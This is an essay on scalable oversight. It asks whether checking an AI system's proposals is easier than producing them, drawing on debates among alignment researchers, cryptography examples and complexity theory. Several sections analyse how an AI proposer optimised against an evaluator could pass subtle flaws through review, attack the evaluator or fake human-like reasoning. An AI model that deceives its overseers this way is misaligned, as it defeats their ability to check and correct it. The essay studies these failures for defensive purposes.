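# Finding the Flaw in a Proposed Solution: When Checking Is as Hard as Solving

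## Why checking was expected to be easier than solving

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Training a machine-learning system requires a way to score its output, and many tasks have no readily available score. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where the score comes from. A program can determine who won a game of Go, and a person can label an image, but nobody can tell how good an economic policy is without waiting years for the result. The usual substitute is a proxy such as user-reported satisfaction, but a system that pursues the proxy hard enough may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

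Many plans for closing this gap assume that judging a proposal (a proof, program, design or plan) takes less work, or less talent, than coming up with it. Critics answer that judging a proposal means searching for its flaws, which may take as much insight as the original discovery. Much of the early argument was about one plan, Paul Christiano's iterated amplification.

### Iterated amplification

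The plan starts with a person, H, who cannot answer a hard question alone but can break it into easier ones. H gets several copies of the current model, X, as assistants. To answer a question Q, H asks X a subquestion Q₁, reads the answer A₁, asks another, and after k rounds writes a final answer A. The model then trains on the pairs (Q, A), so that it learns to produce in one step the answers that took the team many steps. Copies of the improved X then assist H, and the cycle repeats.

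At first X answers at random and is no help to H. X soon learns to copy the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, and X learns the answers to these as well. The process never uses an outside score. The way H splits questions and combines the pieces implicitly defines what counts as a good answer.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research organisation Ought, gives the example of a worker who has 15 minutes to answer "What is 351 × 5019?" The worker can ask one colleague for 300 × 5019, another for 50 × 5019 and a third for 1 × 5019, then add 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019 to get 1,761,669. The colleague asked for 300 × 5019 can ask someone else for 3 × 5019 and append two zeros, and none of the helpers needs to know why anyone wants the product.

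If this tree of subquestions grows without limit, with every worker free to consult more workers of the same kind, the result is HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Nobody could run HCH, but it serves as a target for training. If training goes well, X is a single model that approximates the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that such a team could answer hard questions, because hard thinking can be divided into small tasks for people who each see very little of the whole. The hypothesis also covers understanding long texts. Christiano and colleagues give the example of identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H looks at small parts of the document and asks about still smaller parts, until the questions concern isolated facts.

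The researchers tested the method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network and tracking an item through repeated shuffles of 64 places. X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using tens of thousands of example decompositions where the other model needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm took the place of H, so these were all problems that someone already knew how to split. The researchers noted that the results did not show whether people can split interesting real problems.

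### Solutions that arrive by insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined copies of a bright agent who knows only arithmetic in the morning, can get as far as algebra by evening, and then stops for good. He asked how any number of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error (its second derivatives, which fill a matrix called the Hessian) without ever writing the matrix out. Yudkowsky picked this example because no everyday metaphor conveys it. One can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but nobody builds a working design from a metaphor for Hessian-free optimisation, and nobody without calculus would think of the metaphor.

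The only way Yudkowsky could see to do this was for the workers to carry out, one mechanical step at a time, a program that none of them understood. That would defeat the purpose of building the system out of people, who were chosen because they have decent aims, since those aims can't guide a computation they don't understand.

Christiano thought the difficulty was smaller than it looked. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, he argued that calculus is not a counterexample because whatever people can formalise, they can also distribute among many workers. Intuition, on his view, is a faster way to reach results that formal methods would also reach. He thought people with moderate training could learn to break even the invention of Hessian-free optimisation into parts, and he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked for them two years later, Christiano reported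 reasonable progress on easier questions but admitted that it had been much slower than he had hoped.

Some of the disagreement was about how long each worker gets. Another participant in the thread found it plausible that scientists working in relay for a week each could reproduce any intellectual progress humans have made, but was sceptical that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could do the same. A scientist with a week can learn what earlier scientists found and still have days left to add to it. Ten minutes is too short for that, so the knowledge has to be stored in how the workers are organised rather than in any individual's head.

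Other solutions come all at once. Someone thinks about a problem for months, then finds an answer but can't say what steps led to it. Nobody can hand out those steps as subquestions without being able to write them down.

Christiano proposed replacing the insight with a search instead of breaking it into smaller steps. The system generates candidate solutions by brute force, or samples them from what he called the human proposal distribution, roughly the range of ideas people would produce if asked repeatedly. Nearly all the candidates will be worthless, so a large decomposed process judges them and keeps the good ones. This splits the system into a proposer, which can be quite stupid, and an evaluator, which has to do all the understanding.

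Christiano saw straight away that a powerful search for something the evaluator will accept may turn up a candidate that works by attacking the evaluator. His defence was that the evaluator can be much "larger" than the search that feeds it. He left open whether evaluating a solution can itself be divided into small tasks for workers who each see only a little. He was hopeful, because he expected the work inside the evaluation to be easier in kind. Suppose a candidate conceals a scheming process of its own. That process has to do its thinking somehow, and to expose it the evaluator would need only the kinds of search that the process itself carries out. Evaluation would then lead to easier evaluation, and the argument could proceed by induction without being circular. Much of this argument depends on his expectation that the work gets easier, which he presented as his impression, without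 a proof.

A commenter, Vaniver, objected that brute force is too slow to compete. Christiano replied that the slow process doesn't have to compete, because it only produces training data for the model that has to be fast. Vaniver also argued that a guided search can take safety into account as it goes and rarely consider dangerous candidates, whereas a blind search passes them all to the evaluator. Christiano agreed, conceding that brute force only reduces "find a good solution" to "securely evaluate whether a solution is good".

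### Why the reduction looked like progress

Having a proposed solution still seems like an advantage to anyone who has done a Sudoku. Filling in a hard grid can take an hour, but checking a full one takes only a minute or two, because it means confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Factorisation is similar. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, while checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. The gap becomes enormous with longer numbers, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on it.

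Computer scientists define the difference between solving and checking formally. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm answers every instance in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if every instance whose answer is "yes" has a short certificate, extra material that a checker can confirm within the same kind of limit, and no certificate passes the check when the answer is "no". For example, if the question is whether a half-filled grid, of any size, has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can solve the problem quickly without a certificate. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, some problems have solutions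 that are quick to check, but no quick method of solving them exists.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, turned this into a general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where he argued that evaluation is easier than generation nearly everywhere. For example, people who could never play professional football can tell who is winning, and shoppers who could not build a smartphone can choose between two. Employers can judge work in far less time than it takes to do.

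His most interesting case is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve hours to assess across four reviews, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a conference rejects three papers in four, two committees choosing at random would still agree on about 62% of them. Two committees can also agree on a paper because both missed the same mistake.

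Leike also listed exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising the dog in the encrypted data. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell what is in them without a laboratory. He acknowledged that proposals built to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest ones. If a program might contain a trojan and so cannot safely be run before it is reviewed, rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding the trojan. He thought his examples as a whole strongly suggested that checking is easier than solving in AI alignment research, but said that none of them proves it.

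The principle matters to Leike because his preferred method, recursive reward modelling, depends on it. In this method, people train AI assistants to help them evaluate, use the improved evaluations to train stronger systems, and repeat. This works only as long as evaluation stays easier than generation. Leike observed that iterated amplification in its original form, where the model imitates people who answer subquestions, doesn't use the principle. Christiano's proposer and evaluator use a different version of it. Leike's version requires evaluation to take less effort than generation. Christiano was willing to let evaluation take vastly more effort, provided that it could be divided into pieces and none of them required brilliant insight, so a task could meet one condition and fail the other.

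The principle is still used. By January 2026 Leike was working at Anthropic and hoped to hand alignment research over to AI systems about as good at it as people are. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) expected the handover to be manageable because alignment is the researchers' own field, so they will be able to read and understand what such a system does. He also reported little progress on hard tasks with fuzzy standards of success after much of a year's effort, and said that supervising systems beyond human understanding was an unsolved problem.

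### What the evaluator has to do

Checking a solution can mean finding a flaw or confirming one that has already been reported. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, described a language model that writes a whole code base, far too much for a person to review reliably. A second model reports a bug by giving an input that makes a particular line do something the programmer never intended. Confirming such a report is quick, and Leike is surely right that it is much easier than finding the bug. But the person's job looks easy because the second model has already done the searching.

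Confirming a bug also does not settle whether the code is fit to use. A reviewer who has confirmed ten bugs does not know whether there is an eleventh, and Leike acknowledged that the assistant might not find them all. He said the code base would be easier to evaluate than to write if the assistant were perfect at finding bugs.

Checking can mean confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out, finding a flaw, or establishing that no flaw exists. In Sudoku, these tasks differ little. If a friend says that row four has two sevens, a glance confirms it. Without that hint, one can check all 27 rows, columns and boxes. If they all pass, the grid is correct, because the rules don't restrict anything else.

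If a program takes two 64-bit numbers, one run is enough to confirm a reported failure. But the program has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished roughly a trillionth. Showing that none of them fails therefore requires an argument that covers them all together.

Sometimes nobody can list what would count as a failure. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Running it shows that it solves them, but the user also wants it to do nothing else. The program might also be switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals, and testing it on a thousand more cubes would not reveal this. Christiano accepted that this was a hard problem. He hoped to address it with an overseer that is smarter than the system it inspects and has some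 access to that system's internal workings.

His 2018 evaluator must judge candidates from a search that may have selected them precisely because the evaluator misses their flaws. No one tells it where a flaw is. Does the evaluator only have to confirm flaws, or must it find them, or establish that there are none?

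## The argument that judging a proposal means searching for its flaws

If the evaluator must establish that a proposal has no flaws, its job may be no easier than the proposer's. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To accept a proposal is to claim that no case breaks it.
2. The way to test that claim is to look for a case that breaks it.
3. Finding such a case can take as much insight as inventing the proposal.
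4. So evaluating a proposal can cost as much as generating it.

The first premise is too strict for much ordinary work, because people knowingly accept things with flaws. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who is sceptical of delegating alignment to AI, argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. Christiano was right that the two jobs should be held to the same standard when comparing them.

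A reviewer can also test a proposal by proving that no breaking case exists. But someone has to find the proof, and it rules out only the failures its statement covers.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that finding a flaw can take as much insight as inventing the proposal. Some flaws take no insight to find: the statement that every odd number above 1 is prime fails at 9. Others take a long time to find but not much insight. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that no fifth power is the sum of four others. Nobody found a counterexample until a computer search in 1966 produced 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone with a calculator can confirm in a minute.

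Because of the word "can", the argument establishes only that evaluation is sometimes as hard as generation, which hardly anyone disputes. Christiano said there were plenty of examples, and Leike had listed some himself. To undermine their plans, a critic has to show that evaluation is as hard as generation for the problems that matter, such as judging whether a plan for controlling a powerful AI system is safe. Leike thinks evaluation is easier than generation in academic research, including alignment research.

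### A program that halts

Wentworth's simplest example is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts, so verification is impossible in general. Wentworth thought that people expect checking to be easier than solving because they have in mind puzzles like Sudoku, which belong to the class NP. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are quick to check, so he found it unremarkable that checking is the easy part there.

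Several commenters objected that the example compares two different tasks. The writer has to produce only one program and can choose which, while the checker needs a method that works on every possible program. To match the checker's task, the writer would have to list all the programs that halt, which is also impossible. An overseer of AI only has to judge the program they are given. If it contains no loops and no function that calls itself, the overseer can quickly see that it halts. One commenter said the example would matter only if some particular program were easier to write than to check.

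Another commenter suggested a case where a single instance is hard to check. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who receives only the result must factor it to confirm that it is the product of two primes. The difficulty disappears if the person who made the number also provides the two primes.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, made a general version of this point. Suppose some procedure finds a proof of a claim whenever there is one. A checker can then ignore any proof that comes with the claim and run the procedure itself. So if the checker can choose what counts as a proof, confirming a claim never has to take more work than proving it. This is correct, but it helps only when the proposer could prove that the proposal works. A proposer that samples ideas by brute force, like the one in Christiano's 2018 plan, may come across a good design or a bad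 one without any proof either way, and the evaluator then has to do all the work of finding out which it is.

Christiano replied that the evaluator can reject a proposal that is too hard to check. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments, and some philosophy about what "tall" means, to judge it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, if he asks for a program that halts and gets one that stops only when it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, he can ask for a simpler program. Many websites similarly accept only a simpler notation such as Markdown because it is hard to verify that a stranger's HTML is harmless, and Markdown gives users far fewer ways to do damage.

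Wentworth answered that refusing doubtful cases does not help against an adversary, who will look for a case the evaluator confidently gets wrong. In his view, verification becomes hard when the checker has to be right about every possible input and someone else picks the input. Christiano largely agreed about the source of the difficulty. An attacker can put all their effort into hiding one hole, while a defender has to spread attention over the whole program. But he pointed out that a correct report of a security hole is usually easy to confirm, and that AI systems could supply the reports. He challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that people would struggle to recognise even after being shown it. Christiano had looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise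 the tricks once someone pointed them out.

Wentworth replied that nobody would notice such vulnerabilities even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano sensibly answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so one can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, or ten, or a hundred. He added that if Alice can't convince anyone that she has found a hole, she can prove it by breaking into the system.

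As another commenter pointed out, programmers who confirm and fix reported problems one at a time still don't know when they have fixed the last one. Fixing one problem may also bring back another. It is trivial to design a medical test with no false positives, or one with no false negatives, but very hard to design one with neither.

### Goods and code that other people make

Wentworth (2024) argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that buyers can miss a product's flaws even when the companies that make them mean no harm. He looked around his house at his keyboard, carpet, desk, refrigerator and flip-flops, and thought that if he researched one at random in depth, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed, which made his life worse and which he would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix defects that don't affect what people buy.

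One of his examples was a sore neck caused by a chair, desk and screen arranged so that the user's head is at a slightly awkward angle. The user adjusts without thinking, the pain starts much later, and finding the cause takes some investigation. Companies keep making whatever sells, so buyers select for products whose defects they overlook, much as an adversary would, even though nobody designed the chair to deceive anyone.

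Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim. The claim is that verification is easier than generation, and a house full of overlooked defects shows only that verification isn't easy. To refute the claim, Wentworth would have to argue that he could build a better refrigerator from scratch more easily than he could notice what is wrong with his own. Another commenter pointed out that they could tell that a water bottle was watertight and that a pepper grinder ground pepper, without knowing how to make either. Wentworth accepted that some properties are easy to verify and said that people can safely delegate those, but he objected that those properties never include everything that matters.

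This is a good reply to Wentworth about shopping, because a refrigerator with an unnoticed defect is still much better than no refrigerator. For AI, the argument depends on how bad an unnoticed defect can be. Mark Xu, who had worked with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, objected that Wentworth had shown that some properties are hard to verify but wrote as though most important ones were. Wentworth said he didn't need the larger claim, because a single property that nobody can verify is enough to stop people delegating the work if their survival depends on the system having it. His candidates were whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it will build another AI, and whether it applies concepts such as "human" and "dead" to new situations in the way people would.

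These could plausibly be the problems that matter, though Wentworth listed them without showing that they are hard to verify. Xu pointed out that people can detect some of the many forms of deception. Each case they catch is evidence about how often their training methods produce deceptive systems, and they can change the methods or stop. Xu still thought that developers committed to building a powerful system probably couldn't find everything that could kill them, because people understood so little about these systems.

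The comments on Wentworth's post also contain an example from software, in which he hires a contractor to write part of an app and gets back a large chunk of C code. He needs to know that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can in principle prove both by checking the code against a specification, an explicit statement of what the code must do. But Wentworth thought that writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the code, even if he knew exactly what he wanted, which he often doesn't. He also expected a good security engineer to distrust the assumptions built into the tool.

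One commenter observed that nobody can write down a procedure, even an absurdly slow one, for picking the refrigerator that best serves Wentworth's long-term values, so computing power is not the obstacle. Waiting for results may not help either. In another of Wentworth's examples, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and a mistake in any part ruins it. When the launch fails, the worker who made the yellow connector still doesn't know whether the connector was at fault, and finding out would be a large project in itself.

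Commenters disagreed about how much trouble a good reviewer would have with the contractor's code. One said that writing code is often easier than validating someone else's, because programmers can stick to techniques they understand well, while reviewers have to deal with whatever they are given. Another replied that a good reviewer who can't follow some code will ask for an explanation or a simpler version, so the real danger is code that the reviewer has misread but feels sure about. This commenter thought such cases were rare, but conceded that bugs get past good reviewers anyway.

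### Ciphers

Cryptographers have long dealt with proposals that look sound but aren't. In a 1998 issue of his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier told amateurs that anyone, from a beginner to the best in the field, can create a cipher that they themselves can't break. The writer Cory Doctorow later named this Schneier's law. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier traced the idea back to Charles Babbage, who wrote in 1864 that everyone who knows even a moderate amount about deciphering is convinced they can construct a cipher that nobody else can solve. Schneier's slightly different point was that people who fail to break their own cipher take this as evidence that it is unbreakable, when it may only show that they aren't good at breaking ciphers. He therefore asks designers what they have broken.

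Schneier's summary was "Creating a cipher is easy. Analyzing it is hard." He thought anyone could have designed something like Twofish, his team's own cipher, which the team spent more than 1,000 hours analysing. On this account, evaluating a cipher takes more work than generating one. But the easy work produces only a cipher that might be secure. A designer who wants one that deserves trust must also analyse it or get others to do so, so the comparison depends on whether those 1,000 hours count as designing Twofish or evaluating it.

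Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, disagreed with Christiano about this in the comments on Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). The post proposed building an AI system good enough to help find better alignment methods, instead of trying to solve alignment once and for all. One participant worried that if alignment proposals are hard to evaluate, people with good ones will struggle to convince anyone. Dai expected the opposite problem, because people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography shows. He also asked how people who did learn to distrust their first impressions and keep looking for flaws would know when it was safe to stop and run the system.

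Christiano thought there was basically no question that recognising a good cipher is easier than creating one, and that recognising an attack is easier than inventing one. Dai responded with the example of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. Dai guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had put into learning to recognise a good cipher, including discovering the attacks it has to withstand. Nobody can prove that AES is secure, and Dai suggested that if someone worked out how, finding a good cipher would be trivial compared with all the earlier effort. Dai added that cryptography is easier than alignment and that philosophy might be a better analogy.

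Christiano also thought that many of the failures Dai had in mind came from fairly obvious gaps, which people would have tried to fix if they had had cheap AI labour. Four years later they had it, and some of the flaws it found fit his description. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents generate and test possible attacks on published cryptographic constructions, then reviewed the results himself. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. One was a commitment scheme, which is meant to hold a sender to a single message but could be opened to any message. In every case the mistake was in what people had built on a hard mathematical problem, and the problem itself was unaffected. Two kinds of mistake recurred. In one, a publicly known operation, sometimes as simple as multiplying by zero, revealed something the construction had to hide.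 In the other, the designers' calculations used a different probability distribution from the one they claimed. Each finding came with an exact example of the failure, so others could confirm it without repeating the search.

Other flaws took new mathematics to find. HAWK is a method for signing digital documents, designed to withstand quantum computers. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that it had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. Using this symmetry cut the work needed to recover a secret key in the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the new attack takes three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At the same rate,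 the old one would take about 28,000 years. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the US government's process for choosing new standards.

Experts had failed to find this flaw in two years, but they could confirm it once they saw it. That supports both Dai's point about how hard the search can be and Christiano's about how easy it is to recognise an attack. Sixty hours isn't very long, though, so the search's apparent difficulty in 2024 depended partly on who was searching.

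Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes a better attack on a weakened version of AES, which scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the standard ten. The attack removes a guessing step from an older one, making it 200 to 800 times faster. It is still impractical and leaves the full cipher safe, but cryptographers had studied AES for more than 25 years without finding it. Searching for flaws can also raise confidence in a design. Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) covers four later Anthropic papers on the lattice mathematics behind two new encryption standards. One describes a quantum attack that would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three support the security of such systems.

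### Do most good-looking proposals fail?

Wentworth had opened the discussion of Leike's post with a different worry, that training an AI system to produce alignment strategies that look promising to a reviewer also trains it to produce strategies that fool the reviewer. He called this a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

Christiano thought the danger varied by field. In mathematics, recognising a good idea is far easier than having one, even without a formal statement to check it against. In other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements, and recognising a good idea is only a little easier than having one. He put alignment somewhere in between. Wentworth said that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because people there have found robust definitions of the things they care about, and alignment researchers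 haven't. Christiano replied that people can recognise a robust definition much more easily than they can come up with one.

Two participants tried to settle the matter by counting. Thomas Kwa considered all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts that are 10,000 bits long. Perhaps 2²⁰⁰ of these are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A promising-looking proposal picked at random then has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being correct. When another participant asked how careful the reviewer was, the answer was that more time would help but not enough. There might be 2³⁰⁰ persuasive proposals if the review is a quick step in training, 2²⁰⁰ if Christiano studies each one for a month, and 2¹⁵⁰ if he has five years. Even with five years, there would be about a thousand trillion bad proposals for every good one.

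Wentworth made a similar argument about ten-page documents. Adding a complicated requirement to a long list of possibilities usually shrinks the list exponentially. Being good is a complicated requirement beyond looking good, so proposals that meet both requirements should be exponentially rarer than proposals that look good.

This doesn't necessarily follow, because the second requirement may add little to the first. Every completed Sudoku grid that passes all 27 checks is correct, so also requiring it to be correct rules out no grids. How many good-looking proposals are bad depends on the reviewer's ability, which was the point in dispute. The numbers in Kwa's example are also made up, and nobody chooses proposals by drawing texts at random.

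Christiano objected that the same counting would apply to people. It would imply that when a person tries to write something that looks like good alignment work, almost everything they write is persuasive but wrong, which he thought was only partly true. He preferred to ask whether deceiving a reviewer would be easier than doing good work. He thought deception was obviously easier when the review was short, but he expected that doing the work would rapidly become easier in a long review with equally well-informed critics pointing out holes.

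Wentworth answered that people know how they arrived at their own proposal, which the finished document doesn't show, so they can trust the process as well as the result. They can often explain their thinking to others too, and a whole train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. He doubted that this advantage would carry over to an AI system, whose thinking may be so unlike a person's that inventing a human-looking explanation is easier than reasoning that way.

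Toward the end of the exchange, Christiano took Wentworth to be saying that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is almost perfect, and called that claim obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

### How far to trust a catch rate

How good an evaluator needs to be depends on what share of the proposals are flawed. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is good, and the evaluator accepts every good proposal and catches 99% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts the good one and about ten flawed ones, so only about 9% of the proposals it accepts are good. If it catches 99.9% of the flawed ones, it accepts about one flawed proposal for each good one, and the share of accepted proposals that are good rises to about 50%. If it catches 99.99%, it accepts about one flawed proposal for every ten good ones, and the share rises to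 about 91%.

Rejecting good proposals does less harm than accepting flawed ones. Suppose the evaluator catches 99.99% of flawed proposals but also rejects half of the good ones. The share of accepted proposals that are good falls only from 91% to 83%, and the developers have to generate twice as many proposals to get the same number of good ones. Leike argued in the discussion of his post that computing power can make up for rejecting good proposals, so it matters most to avoid accepting bad ones. He thought it unlikely that unaided people could avoid accepting any bad proposals, though he wasn't certain they would fail with the first systems that do useful alignment research.

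An evaluator's catch rate is an average over a particular set of flawed proposals, but the calculation treats it as a fixed property of the evaluator. Suppose 989 of the 999 flawed proposals have obvious flaws, which the evaluator always catches, and the other ten have subtle flaws, which it never catches. Its catch rate is 99%, and it accepts eleven proposals, only one of which is good.

Suppose the developers then train the proposer on the proposals that passed, until it produces only proposals like those eleven. One in eleven of its proposals is now good, up from one in 1,000. But all the remaining flaws are subtle ones that the evaluator misses, so it accepts every proposal, and only 9% of them are good. The evaluator hasn't changed, but its catch rate has fallen from 99% to zero. If it still caught 99% of the flawed proposals, about 91% of those it accepted would be good. If the proposer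 keeps looking for new ways to pass, and subtle flaws are easier to come up with than good ideas, the share of good proposals will fall further.

For the same reason, an evaluator's record with proposals from people may be weak evidence of how well it will judge proposals from a trained model. One participant in the thread noted that people make honest mistakes, but nobody has selected their proposals for looking secure while being insecure. Another thought the problem arises only if developers reward a model for pleasing human evaluators. A model that imitates existing alignment research would be no more misleading than the research it copies, and might still speed up the work a great deal.

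Asking for another proposal, as Christiano suggested, also gives a bad proposer more chances. If an evaluator catches 99% of flawed proposals and each attempt is independent, a proposer with no good ideas will need 100 attempts on average to get a flawed proposal accepted. A proposer that learns from each rejection may need far fewer.

Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client with no training in cryptography who wanted to design his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's company broke the first version in a day. After the client fixed it, they broke the second in two days, and then they broke the third. The fourth survived the 40 hours of analysis that the contract paid for, and the client went away happy. Schneier thought the client was in a way worse off than when he started. Any competent cryptographer who looked at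 the first version would have told him it was obviously flawed. The fourth might be no more secure, but its flaws would take longer than a few days to find, and he had a written analysis to show to buyers.

The client, who wasn't trying to deceive anyone, fixed the flaws the reviewers found and left the ones they missed. Schneier didn't object to the cycle of breaking and fixing, which he said is how most good cryptographic systems became good. His example was IPSec, a standard for securing internet traffic. A committee designed it in public while outsiders, who had no 40-hour limit, looked for flaws and argued over the details.

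## What complexity theory says about the cost of finding a flaw

Schneier's client gave his reviewers a cipher with no argument that it was secure, so they had to think up attacks themselves. If he had also given them a proof, they could have checked its steps. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, shows that the form of a proposal can determine whether a simple program finds its flaw in seconds or no known method could find it within the lifetime of the universe.

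### Search problems

The classes P and NP contain yes-or-no problems, but an evaluator looking for a flaw wants the flaw itself. *Downward Self-Reducibility in TFNP* (Harsha, Mitropolsky and Rosen, 2022) defines a search problem as a set of pairs (x, y), where y is a solution to x. In flaw search, x is a proposal and y is a flaw in it. A search problem is an NP search problem if its solutions are short and quick to check, in the same sense as for NP.

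A search problem is total if every x has at least one solution. *Separations in Proof Complexity and TFNP* (Göös, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of factoring, which is total because every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, however hard it is to find. Flaw search is total when something guarantees that the proposal has a flaw. For instance, a proof that ends in a contradiction must have at least one wrong step. Without such a guarantee, the evaluator may be looking for a flaw that doesn't exist.

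This guarantee probably makes the search easier in the worst case. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a quick method for any of them would give a quick method for every problem in NP. One of them is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a given logical formula true. The class coNP is defined like NP, but with short certificates for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. Nimrod Megiddo showed that a total NP search problem cannot be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP, as Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2018) recall in *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions*.

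Suppose someone could translate every formula into an instance of a total search problem, so that any solution reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. Because the problem is total, the instance has a solution even when the formula is unsatisfiable. That solution would then be a short certificate that nothing satisfies the formula. Few computer scientists believe that every unsatisfiable formula has such a certificate, so total search problems are probably not NP-complete. They can still be too hard to solve in practice, as factoring seems to be.

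### A proof written out in full

In a formal proof, each line is either an axiom or follows from cited earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. To check a line, a program looks up the cited lines and compares them with the rules, so a proof of a million lines takes a million small checks. If the conclusion is false, one pass through the proof will find a wrong line, and the program needs no information about the theorem's subject. *Provable Reductions in TFNP* (Fleming, Grosser and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works for every formal proof system.

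The pass works because the proposer has already done the hard part, breaking the argument into steps so small that a rule covers each one. It also depends on the rules being sound. Proving that the pass will always find a wrong line in a proof of a false statement requires proving that the rules never lead from true statements to false ones. For strong proof systems, this can require strong mathematical assumptions, and Fleming and colleagues use that fact to construct fast algorithms whose correctness is arbitrarily hard to prove.

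### A proof too long to write out

Some proofs have too many lines for anyone to read or even store. Goldberg and Papadimitriou consider a proof given as a circuit, in effect a small program, that takes a line number and outputs that line and the numbers of the earlier lines it relies on. A circuit that takes a 100-bit line number can describe a proof of 2¹⁰⁰ lines, which a machine checking a billion lines a second would need about 40 trillion years to check. HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, is similar in that nobody could write the tree down, but one could imagine asking for the answer at any point in it.

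In the Wrong Proof problem, two lines of such a proof contradict each other, and the task is to find a line that doesn't follow in the way the circuit specifies. Because the rules are consistent, such a line always exists, so the problem is total. You can quickly confirm an error in a suspected line by calling up that line and the ones it cites, but finding a flawed line can be very hard.

The argument for this uses false proofs built around problems that already seem hard. One example starts with a function that has more possible inputs than possible outputs, so two inputs must share an output, which is called a collision. One half of the proof shows, correctly, that a collision exists. The other half wrongly concludes that there is none by going through the pairs of inputs in order and adding, at each stage, that the next pair doesn't collide. Its lines are valid until it reaches a pair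 that does, so anyone who finds a wrong line has also found a collision.

A hash function condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Digital signatures are safe only if nobody can produce a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. If the function in the false proof is a good hash function, finding the wrong line is as hard as finding a collision. Goldberg and Papadimitriou prove that Wrong Proof is at least as hard as every problem in five well-known classes of total search problems. Each class corresponds to an elementary argument that proves something exists without giving a quick way to find it.

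Their proof system is a powerful one, in which a line can define a new function for later lines to use. The search can be hard in much simpler systems too. In resolution, every line is a list of possibilities joined by "or", and there is essentially one rule: from "C or p" and "D or not p", conclude "C or D". Here is a short resolution proof with a mistake in it:

1. Ann is coming or Bob is coming. (Premise)
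2. Ann isn't coming or Bob is coming. (Premise)
3. Bob isn't coming or Cal is coming. (Premise)
4. Cal isn't coming or Ann is coming. (Premise)
5. Bob is coming. (From 1 and 2)
6. Bob isn't coming. (From 3 and 4)
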